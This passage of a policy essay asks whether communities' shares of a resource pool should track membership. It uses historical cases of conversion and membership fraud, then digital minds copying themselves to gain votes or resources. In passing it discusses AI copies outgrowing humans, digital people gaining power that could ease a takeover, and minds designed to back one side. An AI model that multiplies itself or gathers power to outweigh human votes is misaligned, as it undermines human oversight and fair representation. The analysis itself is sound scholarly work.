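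### Why a convert is worth more than a birth

Recruiting is faster than having children, because a recruit can join as an adult. It also raises an indexed share more. At the start of the example, a convert from A raises B's share from 40% to 41%, because the total number of people stays the same, while a birth raises it to 40.6%.

A convert from a rival raises any community's share of the pool by 1/*N*, but a birth raises a larger community's share by less. One convert is worth about 1.7 births to B and about ten to a community with 90 of the 100 members, so large communities have the strongest reason to prefer recruiting. If the pool is votes, B needs 21 births or 11 converts from A to outnumber A.

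A recruiting race may still waste less than a race to have children. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 people are open to persuasion, and that A and B win them in proportion to what each spends. A and B then compete for 20 units a year and, by the same reasoning as before, spend half of that. This is 10% of the pool, whereas two equal communities spent half of the pool in the race to have children.

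Under indexing, each person has the same amount before and after a conversion, so nobody gains personally. Leaders, or an agent acting for a worldview, have the reason to recruit, because they want B's total to be larger.

Under indexing, communities want recruits who have no material reason to come. Fixed shares produce the opposite problem, in which people want to join a community that has a reason to turn them away. Once B has 120 members living on 40 units, anyone who moves to A goes from 0.33 units to 0.98, and A's existing members each lose a little. The best statistical evidence concerns people who stood to gain personally, so it shows how readily people switch but much less about how hard communities would recruit.

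### Choosing a child's ethnicity in China

When Chinese parents belong to different ethnic groups, they choose one of the two ethnicities for each child at birth. The child customarily takes the father's. But minority status brought extra points in college entrance exams and, under the one-child policy, could later allow the child to have two children.

In *Individual vs. Social Motives in Identity Choice*, Jia and Persson (2019) used census data from 1982 to 2005 to study about 125,000 children of Han majority fathers and ethnic minority mothers. Provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times between 1976 and 1984, so they could compare children born in the same places before and after it. Before the policy, 41% of these children took their mother's minority ethnicity, and afterwards the share was 7.8 percentage points higher. They found no sign that the places with the largest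 responses had already been changing before the policy.

The response depended heavily on local custom. The increase was 10.3 points in prefectures where fewer than half of such families had chosen the mother's ethnicity in the early 1970s, and 3.1 points elsewhere. Jia and Persson attribute the difference to how neighbours judge fathers. Breaking the custom is shameful where few fathers do it, but each family that does makes it less shameful for the next, so a material benefit can start a larger shift. Where many families already ignore the custom, there is less shame to remove, and the fathers who still follow it start to look admirable. A community with a strong norm against leaving may therefore be less secure than it looks.

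This study is only indirect evidence about value communities, because ethnicity isn't a set of values and newborns have no beliefs. Its most relevant finding, a smaller one, is that families responded less to the benefits when the mother's ethnic group was more religious. Perhaps a label is harder to adopt for exam points when it comes with obligations.

A label can also acquire meaning later. The *Identities* paper *Official classification, affirmative action and self-identification* reports interviews with Chinese college students who are officially Hui, a mostly Muslim minority, but have one Hui and one Han parent. Most identified more as Hui than as mixed. Students at ordinary, mainly Han universities tended to treat their ethnicity as a symbolic label, while those at a university for minorities felt that classmates and teachers expected them to behave like Hui. An agreement that counts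 people by declared identity might similarly turn some nominal members into real ones, given enough time and social pressure.

### Caste and land in colonial Punjab

At the end of the nineteenth century, British officials in Punjab feared that indebted landowners would lose their land to moneylenders and then revolt. A law that took effect in June 1901 named certain castes as agricultural and allowed their members to sell or mortgage land only to one another. From 1902, the government also used the list to decide who could receive newly irrigated land in the canal colonies. Belonging to a listed caste became very useful in a province where 89% of people lived in the countryside.

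If people were passing themselves off as members of the listed castes, those castes should have grown unusually fast after the law. Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, followed 86 caste groups through the censuses from 1881 to 1921. The listed castes had grown more slowly than the others before 1901, but after the law the difference in growth rates shifted in their favour by about 8 percentage points a decade. There was no such shift in the neighbouring princely states, where the law didn't apply, and no similar break around 1891 or 1911.

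Higher birth rates can't explain the change, because in 1911 children under 11 made up a slightly smaller share of the listed castes than of the others. Migration can't explain it either, since the result held even under the extreme assumption that everyone who moved into British Punjab after 1901 belonged to a listed caste and everyone who left did not. Cassan concludes that about 656,000 people had switched by 1921, or 7.5% of the people in castes that the law left out. The shift was up to three times as large in districts with access to canal land.

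If 7.5% of A's members switched to B, B's indexed share would rise from 40% to 44.5% in twenty years. A difference in births like that between smaller and larger religious groups in Indonesia would raise it only to about 42.5% in a generation, even if the whole difference were strategic. The comparison is rough, because few agreements would offer individuals anything as valuable as the right to buy farmland. Still, it suggests that parties who fear a race for numbers should worry more about switching than about births.

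These people changed what they told officials, but probably not what they believed. The listed castes had little reason to recruit them, since each newcomer was another competitor for land. Still, some of the switching was collective. Officials reported that whole groups often applied to change their designation, and census reports describe castes claiming a connection with one already on the list. A community's leaders can relabel many people at once, so switching can change a group's numbers faster than births can.

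### Iceland's Zuists

Iceland comes closer to a written index. The state pays each registered religious or life-stance organisation a set amount from general taxation for every member aged 16 or over, so when a member changes organisation, the payment goes to the new one.

In 2015 Iceland's Zuists, who professed to worship the gods of ancient Sumer, had four members, and an official had begun to deregister them. That November, new leaders promised to give members the money the state paid the association. *Behold, the power of Zuism* (South China Morning Post) reports that more than 3,100 people, almost 1% of Iceland's population, joined within two weeks. *Zuism* (Nash 2021), a history of the movement, reports that the association received more than 32 million krónur in 2016 and more than 31 million in 2017. That is roughly 10,000 krónur a member each year, or less than $100.

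Few people can have joined to get rich, then. Iceland Monitor's *Icelanders flocking to the Zuist religion* (2015) reported that the tax authorities had also warned that members would owe income tax on any refund. The Zuists said they wanted to end state funding of religion and would then dissolve, which made joining an easy way to protest. Birgitta Jónsdóttir, a Buddhist and a member of parliament for the Pirate Party, said she had joined because of the issues and didn't expect to get her money back. A local politician from another party thought that people joined either for the money or to protest, and that nobody joined to practise the religion. The association's lawyers denied that the refund had caused the growth, which is hard to believe given the timing.

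By outside estimates, members received only about 6.6 million krónur in refunds, around a tenth of what the state paid in those two years. The state suspended its payments in early 2019 because of doubts about whether the association was genuine. In 2020 prosecutors charged the two brothers behind it with embezzlement and money laundering. By 2021 membership had fallen to 838.

Under a per-head payment, leaders can profit by promising recruits part of what each one brings in, without having to convince them of anything. Still, 838 people remained on the roll two years after the payments had stopped, probably more from inertia than from belief in Sumerian gods. Established churches benefit from the same inertia. Icelanders whose parents belong to the same organisation join it automatically at birth, and Nash quotes a Zuist elder as saying that most never bother to leave.

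### Conversion campaigns in colonial India

Colonial India is the most important case of organised conversion between rival communities, and shows how hard it is to tell why leaders recruit. From the 1870s the census sorted Indians by religion, so people could see which communities were gaining. In 1906 a delegation of Muslim leaders asked the viceroy for separate representation, arguing that the census exaggerated the Hindu majority by including low-caste people who were not properly Hindus. A law of 1909 created separate electorates, in which only Muslims voted for the Muslim seats. The next year, the census commissioner proposed listing some low castes apart from other Hindus.

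Hindu organisations protested because millions of people were at stake. The Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, stepped up its *shuddhi* ("purification") ceremonies, which formally brought low-caste people and converts to other religions into the Hindu community. The historian Kenneth Jones says the census played a large role in this, because it let leaders measure religious decline and campaign about it.

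The best-known shuddhi campaign began in 1923 among the Malkana Rajputs near Agra, who were Muslim in name but kept many Hindu customs. Swami Shraddhanand, an Arya Samaj leader, organised mass ceremonies, and his side claimed tens of thousands of conversions. Muslim organisations sent preachers to the same villages to keep the Malkanas in Islam. This work was called *tabligh* (conveying the message of the religion), and the historian Yoginder Sikand describes much of it as a response to shuddhi. Later in the decade, Muhammad Ilyas founded what became the Tablighi Jamaat, which focused on teaching nominal Muslims to practise their faith.

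Representation can't be the whole explanation. The Arya Samaj was already performing shuddhi in the 1880s, well before separate electorates, partly in response to Christian and Muslim missionaries. The 1923 campaign also followed the collapse of a Hindu-Muslim alliance against British rule and a rebellion in Malabar, on the south-west coast, in which rebels forced Hindus to convert. C. S. Adcock, another historian, argues that treating shuddhi as a contest over numbers hides its connection to caste, since low-caste people used it to demand better treatment from other Hindus. Hindu Rajputs had also offered to accept the Malkanas.

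A single movement also often mixed religious and political aims. *Making New Muslim Arains*, a dissertation about a lower-status Muslim community in Punjab, describes leaders who promoted Islamic reform, a family tree reaching back to early Arabia, and political participation through a caste association.

A further difficulty with the representation story is that a convert in 1923 didn't add any seats. The main Hindu-led and Muslim parties had agreed on the proportions of seats in 1916, and the constitution of 1919 largely kept them. Muslims were to have half the elected Indian seats in Punjab and 30% in the United Provinces, where most Malkanas lived and Muslims were only about 14% of the population. These were close to fixed shares. Leaders who recruited for political weight must have been thinking about the next negotiation, or about influence outside the councils. Fixed shares therefore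 remove the reward for recruiting only if the parties believe nobody will reopen the agreement.

### Whether shares should follow converts

Supporters of indexing can argue that persuasion is the best reason for a share to change. If members of A listen to B's arguments and come to agree with them, fewer people hold A's values, and A's share should shrink if it is meant to reflect support. An adult convert has made a choice, unlike a child born into B. Indexing also gives ordinary members some power over their leaders. If B's leaders build their unwanted cathedral, they lose a unit a year for each member who leaves in disgust.

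But good reasons are only one way to win converts. With 60 units to B's 40, A can pay for 50% more preachers, and each convert brings in money for more. A community can also attract people by asking less of them, and the Zuists asked for almost nothing. For an agent acting for a demanding worldview, the easiest way to enlarge its share might be to make that worldview less demanding, which would defeat the purpose of having a share.

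Indexing also gives leaders a reason to stop people leaving. A loses a full unit whenever a member leaves, so its leaders gain from making apostasy frightening or expensive.

Fixed shares remove the reward for recruiting and the material penalty for losing members, though communities that believe they have the truth will presumably go on preaching. Fixed shares also disadvantage converts, who can't bring any weight to the community they join. If 59 of A's 60 members converted to B, the one who stayed would control 60 units, and the other 99 people would share 40. Someone could defend this as keeping a promise to A's founders, but not as giving weight to the values people now hold. In an agreement meant to last for centuries, that seems a worse defect than some wasteful recruiting.

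The parties can reduce the waste by counting a switch only after a waiting period. Zuist membership fell by more than 70% between 2016 and 2021, so a five-year wait would have excluded most of the people who joined in the rush. A wait would do little about people who change a declared identity for a lasting benefit, as in Punjab, because they have good reason to keep up the claim. It also would not catch false entries on the rolls.

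The parties could also let shares follow switches but not births. Each convert from A would move one person's portion of A's share to B, while a birth in B would not change the shares. Twenty converts would then change the starting shares from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60, as under full indexing, but B could triple its numbers through births without taking anything from A. B would still gain from recruiting, and A would still gain from holding on to its members, so the parties would also need to protect anyone who wanted to leave.

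## Copying digital minds to gain weight

A community has to persuade its recruits, and they can later leave, as most of the Zuists did. Children take years to grow up and may reject their parents' values. If some of B's members were digital minds, B could avoid these problems by copying one of them. The copy would already be an adult and would start with the same convictions as the original.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that people could build computers quickly as long as the minds running on them earned enough to pay for the hardware, so a digital population might grow exponentially until something else stopped it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with the same motives. Copies of a mind that wants more cathedrals would all want the same cathedrals and would work together, rather than compete for money as copies of a mind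 that wants to be rich would. Value communities presumably have many members whose goals don't refer to themselves.

Shiller (2025) suggests in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, but the estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Today's AI agents may not be minds, but they show how easily one person can multiply participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over 1.5 million accounts. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind those accounts, or one for every 88 agents.

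### When a member costs almost nothing

Two equal communities racing to grow under indexing still spend half of a 100-unit pool on members, but copying greatly increases how many members that buys:

| Yearly cost of a member | Members of both communities | Spent on members | Per-head amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.002 |

When copying takes few resources, the race is therefore much harder on anyone who needs many resources to stay alive. If a human needs 1 unit a year, her share in the last row is one five-hundredth of that.

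The result is quite different if only one side copies. Suppose A's 60 members refuse, perhaps because they think copying people is wrong, while B can add copies that each use 0.001 units a year. B, which starts with 40 members, keeps adding copies until the two communities have about 2,450 members between them. This takes B about six doublings and reduces A's indexed share from 60% to 2.4%. The copies use only about 2.3 units a year, so little of the pool is wasted, but A still loses nearly all of its share. Judging indexing only by how much of the pool a race would use up misses this loss.

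Even temporary copies could increase a community's share. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. If every copy received a full share, the monster could split to take resources and win elections. Under an agreement that counts members once every ten years, it would need to stay divided only during the count.

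### Basic income and elections

Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary egalitarian principles would cause trouble even if nobody meant harm. An equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to survive (see the case for fixed shares). If the government instead spent money wherever it did the most good, it would fund another year of life for a digital mind before another day for a human. To avoid both outcomes, they think, a society would have to favour humans over minds with equal status and greater need, or restrict how digital minds reproduce.

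A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that paying humans more wouldn't be unfair discrimination, since few people object when disabled people receive extra benefits for their greater needs. That seems right, but paying by need settles how much each person should get without limiting how many people there are. Suppose a pool of 100 units has to support 60 humans who need 1 unit each and digital minds who need 0.001 each. The humans take 60 units, and the remaining 40 run out at the forty-thousandth digital mind. The post also argues that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support than humans, and if they turn out to be expensive, the money will last longer.

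Any guaranteed income would eventually fail if the population grew without limit. For humans this is a problem only in the very long run, but Bostrom and Shulman argue that copying makes it immediate for digital minds.

Elections are even more vulnerable to copying. B needs 21 extra members to outvote A, which at 0.001 units each would require 0.021 units a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

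The philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make much the same point in *Artificial Persons*, using the theory of justice. They say that "one person, one vote" presupposes that persons are separate and easy to count, and that it isn't obvious how many votes a system should get if it can copy itself and merge again. They leave that question open.

### Shared votes, bonds and permits

If copies have to share their maker's vote, a person who makes 99 copies becomes one of a hundred people with a hundredth of a vote each. The total stays the same, so there is no incentive to make copies to gain votes. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, an early forum discussion of democracy among copied human minds, noted the attractive consequence that if copies start with the original's opinions, the political balance changes only when somebody changes their mind. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a similar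 approach for the law in general, with legal identity attached to a property-holding body rather than to each copy inside it.

Dividing income among copies is more harmful than dividing votes. A mind can survive with a hundredth of a vote, but another participant in the forum discussion worried that a hundredth of one person's property and guaranteed minimum might be too little to live on.

A bond is meant to address that problem. It applies Parental Provision but requires the maker of a mind to pay for its support in advance. At a 3% return, the maker of a mind that costs 0.001 units a year would have to deposit about 0.033 units to support it indefinitely.

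But a bond does very little to discourage copying to gain weight. Under indexing, B's first extra member brings it 0.59 units a year, so B recovers the deposit in about three weeks. To stop the race, the parties would have to charge B the whole 0.59 units every year for as long as the copy existed. This tax on growth would leave B with what a fixed share would have given it. If bonds are the only restriction on voters, the richer community can add more voters by paying for more bonds.

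Permits limit numbers directly, but the parties then have to divide the permits:

- If each community gets permits in proportion to its current membership, the ratio between them never changes, and an indexed share behaves like a fixed one.
- If each gets the same number, the shares drift towards equality. With ten permits a year each, A and B would have 1,060 and 1,040 members after a century.
- If communities can sell permits, the rich one buys weight.

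So a permit scheme doesn't avoid the argument about shares. It also requires much closer policing than limits on births would, because copies aren't visible in public. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware able to run a mind, including private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit.

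Some people would copy minds illegally anyway. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving less political power to minds that come from illegal mass copying, so that nobody gains by making them. A commenter in the forum discussion thought any licensing system would end badly: either most of the population would be unlicensed copies without a vote, or the government would have to hunt them down, because any that were discovered would have a claim to full rights.

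Someone else in the discussion proposed that an illegal copy should take over its maker's vote, property and legal standing. This might deter a selfish person, but not a devoted member of B, who loses nothing she cares about if her vote passes to a copy with identical views.

### Whether a mind's origin should matter

Shulman and Bostrom also endorse two principles against discrimination that seem at first to rule out some of these remedies. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to two beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

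Neither principle guarantees equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger patient, who will benefit more, rather than an older one with the same moral status. They also think practical reasons may sometimes justify treating two beings with the same moral status differently in law. To test such a legal difference, they ask whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities.

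Vote-sharing passes this test fairly well. It applies to anyone who makes copies, whatever they are made of, and it gives the original and the copy equal fractions of a vote. One version in the forum discussion also covers children, so two parents and their three children would share two votes. An exact copy remembers deciding to make a copy, so it has less reason to complain than a child would have about its parents' choices. A mind copied without its consent has no such memory, and halving its vote would be hard to justify.

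Bonds and permits restrict whoever makes a new mind but don't reduce that mind's rights once it exists, so they are compatible with equal status. They do limit reproductive liberty, though the garden-debris case suggests that humans would accept such limits too if they could reproduce fast enough.

Reducing the power of illegal copies is much harder to defend. Two identical minds on neighbouring computers, one with a permit and one without, differ only in their origin, which the ontogeny principle treats as irrelevant. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that this would be legal discrimination between beings of equal status, for the sake of deterrence. Many legal systems once kept children born outside marriage from inheriting, partly to discourage their parents, and most people now think that punished the wrong person. The parties could deter illegal copying just as well by making the copies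 share the existing votes of the community that made them, so that the culprits would lose as much as the copies.

Denying copies any vote would be simplest, but it could wrong them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who lives under laws she can't influence. The paper concludes that this plausibly wrongs her, since rational agents have a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them. Copies may still be denied a vote by default. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median guess was that ten years after the first digital mind, 30% of citizens would want such minds to have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm.

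Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could become a person, with or without feelings, if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, though they don't think current systems qualify. Such persons would have claims on society, but not necessarily the same claims as humans, because they would live so differently. That could justify giving a thousand copies fewer than a thousand votes, but not denying them votes altogether. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

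The two principles have a gap that matters more between communities than within one. As the forum post of objections notes, the substrate principle covers only minds with the same conscious experience. A could accept it and still refuse to count B's copies, arguing that computers can't be conscious. Under indexing, each side's share depends on how this disagreement is resolved. With fixed shares, the parties never have to resolve it, which is an advantage because doing so may be impossible.

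### Copies that diverge, and minds made to order

Two copies who spend thirty years in different places may come to disagree about everything. If they still share a vote, each has half the say of other people because of something they did when they were one person. One forum participant made the natural suggestion that copies should get full votes after a waiting period long enough for them to grow apart. There is a precedent for such a wait, since children already wait about eighteen years to vote.

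Others replied that people could design minds that never diverged, and that such minds would tend to outcompete the others. A rule requiring some percentage of difference would be easy to cheat. If the government required copies to vote differently from their originals, it might as well drop the vote and set policy itself. A waiting period would at least stop people from copying themselves before an election and merging afterwards.

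The parties would also have to say whether the wait for a full vote is measured in calendar time or in the time a mind experiences. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. For a mind running a thousand times faster, a wait of twenty calendar years would mean twenty thousand years of experience without a full vote, while twenty experienced years would pass in about a week.

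A better arrangement might still divide one vote among a person and their copies, but let each copy take its fraction along if it changes communities. If a member of B has made 999 copies and one of them converts to A, a thousandth of a vote moves to A. This extends the idea that shares should change when people switch communities but not when new members are born. A copy that has diverged still has much less influence than an ordinary person, but neither community gains weight by copying.

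Designed minds are a bigger problem than copies because they have no original whose vote they could share. B could also make each new mind slightly different and deny that any of them was a copy. The rule would have to make new minds share the existing votes of whoever made or commissioned them. If a company that belongs to no community makes minds for sale, someone has to decide whose votes those minds share.

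The blog post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman understate this difficulty when they write of adapting human rights to digital minds. It imagines a Senate campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, and the AIs keep posting. Because they were trained to do nothing else, silencing them might be like suffocating a human. The post argues that freedom of speech is a poor guide here because the makers chose what these minds would want. One of the two writers replied in the comments that the propositions were the outline of an abandoned book. He agreed that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but suspected that reasoning from first principles might be no better.

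The example suggests that B could also cheat in an agreement about shares by designing minds that suffer terribly whenever B's share is small. These minds would have a real and urgent need for more of the pool, so a rule that divides resources by need would reward B for creating that need. A rule that divides them by headcount at least would not give B more because its members' need is more intense.

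Shulman and Bostrom's own proposal makes it harder to object to designed voters in general. They ask whether people may engineer new minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans, and they lean towards yes. They argue that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, and that a well-designed mind needn't have suppressed desires that conflict with them. They even suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds committed to preserving the arrangement. But B could use all these arguments to defend a supermajority committed to B. Only the content of the arrangement, or all the parties' agreement to it, could make the human version more acceptable. Without that agreement, it is the mass production of supporters that Shulman and Bostrom warn against.

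### Voting when extra identities are free

Computer scientists had already studied a version of the voting problem, because one person can open many accounts on the internet. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, asked which rules would give nobody a reason to cast extra votes, or to stay at home. He considered rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and allowed them to use chance. He proved that every such rule works like this:

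1. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the votes.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random.
3. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins.
4. If even one voter disagrees, a fair coin decides between them.

With two options, the best available rule is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise flip a coin, even if the count is 100 to 1. A bigger majority can't have a better chance of winning, because then somebody could improve their chances by adding votes.

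*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) describes a way to soften this. Let *c* be the cost of an extra vote, as a fraction of what a voter gains if their side wins. When both sides have some votes, the leading side wins with probability ½ plus *c* times its lead in votes, capped at 1. An extra vote then raises a side's chance of winning by at most *c*, so it isn't worth its cost. If *c* is 0.1, a lead of five votes guarantees a win, so A wins at 60 to 40. In a very large electorate, the majority almost always wins.

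This works only if each voter pays for their own extra votes. If A's 60 members share the cost, each pays little for an extra vote that benefits them all, so the rule has to make that vote count for much less. A's chance of winning at 60 to 40 then falls to about 54%. Wagman and Conitzer show that with *c* at 0.1 and opinion split no more unevenly than two to one, such a rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time as the electorate becomes very large. Value communities would share the cost, so a fee that an ordinary person could afford would do little to protect a vote between them.

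The theorem applies only partly to copied minds, because each copy is a mind that has to live with the result. If one person votes from a hundred accounts, a rule can ignore ninety-nine of them without wronging anyone. But flipping a coin between a hundred copies and a single opponent would be grossly unfair to the copies, especially once they have diverged from one another.

Conitzer's rules are also anonymous, meaning that the outcome depends only on the votes, not on who cast them or who created whom. Vote-sharing avoids the theorem by dropping anonymity, since officials have to know that these hundred voters descend from one person. It therefore depends on good records. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that existing methods for proving that an online account belongs to a unique human, such as biometric checks, don't carry over to AI agents, and that no current standard guarantees that AI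 voters are distinct. Without such a standard, parties who want to allocate votes by headcount would have to restrict who can create voters.

### What fixed shares leave open

A fixed share gives a community nothing extra for copying its members, and it needs no registry of who descends from whom. B's copies must live on B's 40 units. At 0.001 units each, that supports at most 40,000 minds, with nothing left over.

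Even with fixed shares, B might still copy digital minds, because its leaders may want cheap workers. Shulman and Bostrom expect that unrestricted copying could push wages down towards the bare cost of running a mind. If one unusually compliant mind were copied many times to meet demand for its labour, the copies could become what they call "an enormous exploited underclass". Fixed shares protect A from B's growth but don't protect the minds B creates, so the parties would need a separate rule about what lives new minds must have.

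Copying also makes it riskier for A to promise to help B's members if they become very poor. Among humans, few people would have children just to make their community poor enough to qualify. A community that can copy minds could quickly create as many poor members as it liked and ask A to support them. The bond does help here, because if B has to fund each new mind before creating it, A can safely promise to help those who become poor through bad luck.

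The more serious limit is that copies can work, invent and fight outside the agreement. Bostrom and Shulman think fast-growing populations of robots and digital minds would make unclaimed resources much more important, especially in space, where most of the Solar System's resources are. A society with access to these resources could soon become far larger than a society without access, and leave it powerless in a conflict. They think a race to grow may be more likely than an early attack, because an early attack would bring heavy losses, while a community that has grown to overwhelming size could coerce the others with few.

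Suppose A and B are of equal size and have fixed shares of a pool of 100 units, but another 300 units a year outside the pool are divided in proportion to their numbers. By the same formula as before, they will together spend 150 units a year on members, which is more than the whole pool. Fixed shares stop the race to add members only for the resources the agreement covers. Bostrom and Shulman want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars states from claiming territory in space, to reduce the risk of conflict over resources there. Communities that fix their shares would likewise need to agree early on how to divide resources outside the pool, while neither can yet reach most of them.

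## Can future membership be counted?

An index requires a headcount at every recalculation, and the worked example has so far treated the size of B as known. In practice, the parties have to agree on who belongs to B before anyone can count them, and the definition they choose can determine the result.

### Who is a member

Communities can define their members by what people declare, who their parents were, what they do, or whether they are on a register. Suppose 60 people, including 10 children, say they belong to A, and 120, including 50 children, say they belong to B. Thirty of B's childless adults grew up in A. Forty-five adults in A and 35 in B attend a meeting or service every month. A's register also lists 40 people who drifted away years ago and never asked to be removed.

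| Who counts | A | B | A's portion of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who declares | 60 | 120 | 33.3 |
| Adults who declare | 50 | 70 | 41.7 |
| Everyone on the register | 100 | 120 | 45.5 |
| Everyone, by descent | 90 | 90 | 50.0 |
| Adults who attend monthly | 45 | 35 | 56.3 |

So A gets anything from a third of the pool to more than half, although nobody has moved, been born or changed their mind.

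The purpose of a share rules out some of these definitions. If claims belong to persons, the parties need to count everyone exactly once, and attendance is a bad test because people who stay at home still need an income. If a share reflects support for a set of values, descent is a bad test because 30 people who rejected A's values would still count toward its share. Attendance looks better for that purpose, but a political movement may have nothing comparable to the weekly attendance a church can record. Declarations are the easiest to collect, but people can also fake them most easily.

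A change of definition can alter a group's measured share more than decades of growth. Pew used to classify about half of China's people as having no religion. It now counts people as religious only if they formally identify with a religion, which raises the figure for China to about 90%. This change raised Pew's estimate of the world's unaffiliated share in 2010 from 16% to 23%. Over the next decade, Pew measured growth of less than one percentage point.

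### When a community splits or merges

Suppose 30 of B's 120 members leave to found C. Under indexing, the remaining 90 get 50 units and C gets 16.7, and nobody has to decide who inherits anything. A twenty-year delay would complicate this, because C has no membership figure from twenty years ago and someone would have to invent one. Under fixed shares, B's 40 units could be split 30 and 10 by headcount, or 20 to each group. All 40 could also go to whichever group is still B, but it is hard to tell which one that is if the 30 left because the other 90 had changed the creed.

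Scotland had a dispute like this after 1900, when most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another Presbyterian church. A small minority refused to join and argued that the majority had abandoned the church's founding principles. In 1904 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed and awarded the minority all of the old church's property, which was far more than it could use. Parliament passed a law the next year to redivide the property. An agent acting for a worldview would probably side with the Lords, while an agent acting for the members would probably side with Parliament.

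A merger is simpler, since the parties can add the two shares. But the Scottish case shows that they also have to provide for people who refuse to merge. Under rules that favour small communities, such as square-root weights, the parties would have to watch for groups that merge in practice but remain formally separate.

### The Oslo diocese and the telephone directory

Norway pays religious communities for each member, at a rate tied to state spending on the Church of Norway. After the European Economic Area expanded in 2004, the number of immigrants from Poland and Lithuania, both heavily Catholic, grew from under 13,000 in 2006 to more than 125,000 in 2015. Some parishes in the Catholic diocese of Oslo telephoned people whose names suggested they came from a Catholic country, asked whether they were Catholic, and registered those who said yes, and the state had no objection to this.

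By 2011 staff were registering some people without calling them. They took names from the telephone directory and other public registers, according to Borgarting lagmannsrett (2019), the appeal court in the case. The number of members for whom the diocese claimed support rose from 59,874 in 2010 to 120,755 in 2014. Oslo tingrett (2017), the district court, noted that the diocese was also paying Polish speakers to register Polish Catholics, part time at first and full time from March 2013.

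In 2011 someone inside the church warned the bishop of Tromsø that four new members weren't Catholics. The next year, a Baptist congregation in Stavanger found three of its own members on the diocese's list. Norway's Catholic bishops voted in 2013 to write to everyone registered in this way, but nobody sent the letter. The practice ended only in autumn 2014, when people complained to the government and a newspaper ran a series of articles.

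The diocese then wrote to about 65,500 people and set up a call centre. About 85% of those it reached confirmed they were members. Another 6,828 said they were not, and a large group never answered.

The authorities demanded that the diocese repay NOK 40.6 million for 2011 to 2014. The diocese calculated that it had received only about NOK 9.7 million too much, based on who had later agreed to be on its roll. By its account, about three quarters of the repayment therefore concerned Catholics who wanted to be on the roll. It argued that under canon law every baptised Catholic who moves to the diocese belongs to it, but the state accepted only people who had actively joined.

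The count also depended on the cutoff date. For 2015 the diocese had 109,233 members if confirmations from early that year counted, and 80,298 if people had to have confirmed by 1 January. The difference was worth about NOK 14 million.

The appeal court upheld the state's decisions on both points. It thought it reasonable to ask the diocese to contact people before claiming money for them. In a separate criminal case, a court fined the diocese NOK 2 million for grossly negligent fraud and acquitted a former manager. Prosecutors had sought a fine of NOK 5 million (newsinenglish.no, 2017). The Supreme Court then refused to hear the repayment case. newsinenglish.no's *Catholics must pay for fraud* put the total, including municipal support, at around NOK 100 million.

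The diocese also complained that the national churches of other Nordic countries could count their emigrants in Norway from home-country registers, without asking anyone to join again. The appeal court replied that the state had openly agreed to this, and that those churches had reliable central registers, while the Catholic Church has none. That seems fair, but it means that communities that keep good records do better under an index.

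Norwegian taxpayers paid for the false entries. If the pool were fixed, each false entry would instead reduce a rival community's share. The rival would then have a reason to look harder for false entries, but also to challenge genuine members. The Oslo case came to light largely because people objected to being on the list. If B created digital minds to enlarge its roll, they would not object to being on it.

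### Nigeria's censuses

Nigeria has had much worse disputes, because its censuses determined how many federal parliamentary seats and how much money each region received. The 1962 count put the mainly Muslim North below half of the population for the first time. The federal census officer rejected the results, partly because the Eastern Region's figure seemed too high, and the government counted again in 1963.

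*Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021) describes the second attempt, which used almost 150,000 enumerators, as well as inspectors from other regions to keep them honest. It counted 29.8 million people in the North, again more than half the total, and the East's proportion fell from 27% to 22%. Michael Okpara, the East's premier, called the figures "worse than useless". He said that enumerators in the North had counted travellers and had taken husbands' word for the number of women in seclusion. Ahmadu Bello, the North's premier, turned the accusations back on the East and argued that uncounted women would make the North's figure too low.

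According to figures Okpara published, only 57.5% of census districts passed all the statistical tests. In the North 43.4% of districts failed at least one test, and in the West 57.4% did, so inflated counts were probably not confined to one side. The Eastern Region sued the federal government and lost. According to The Conversation's *Nigeria's census has always been tricky*, the East and the neighbouring Mid-West lost five seats in parliament.

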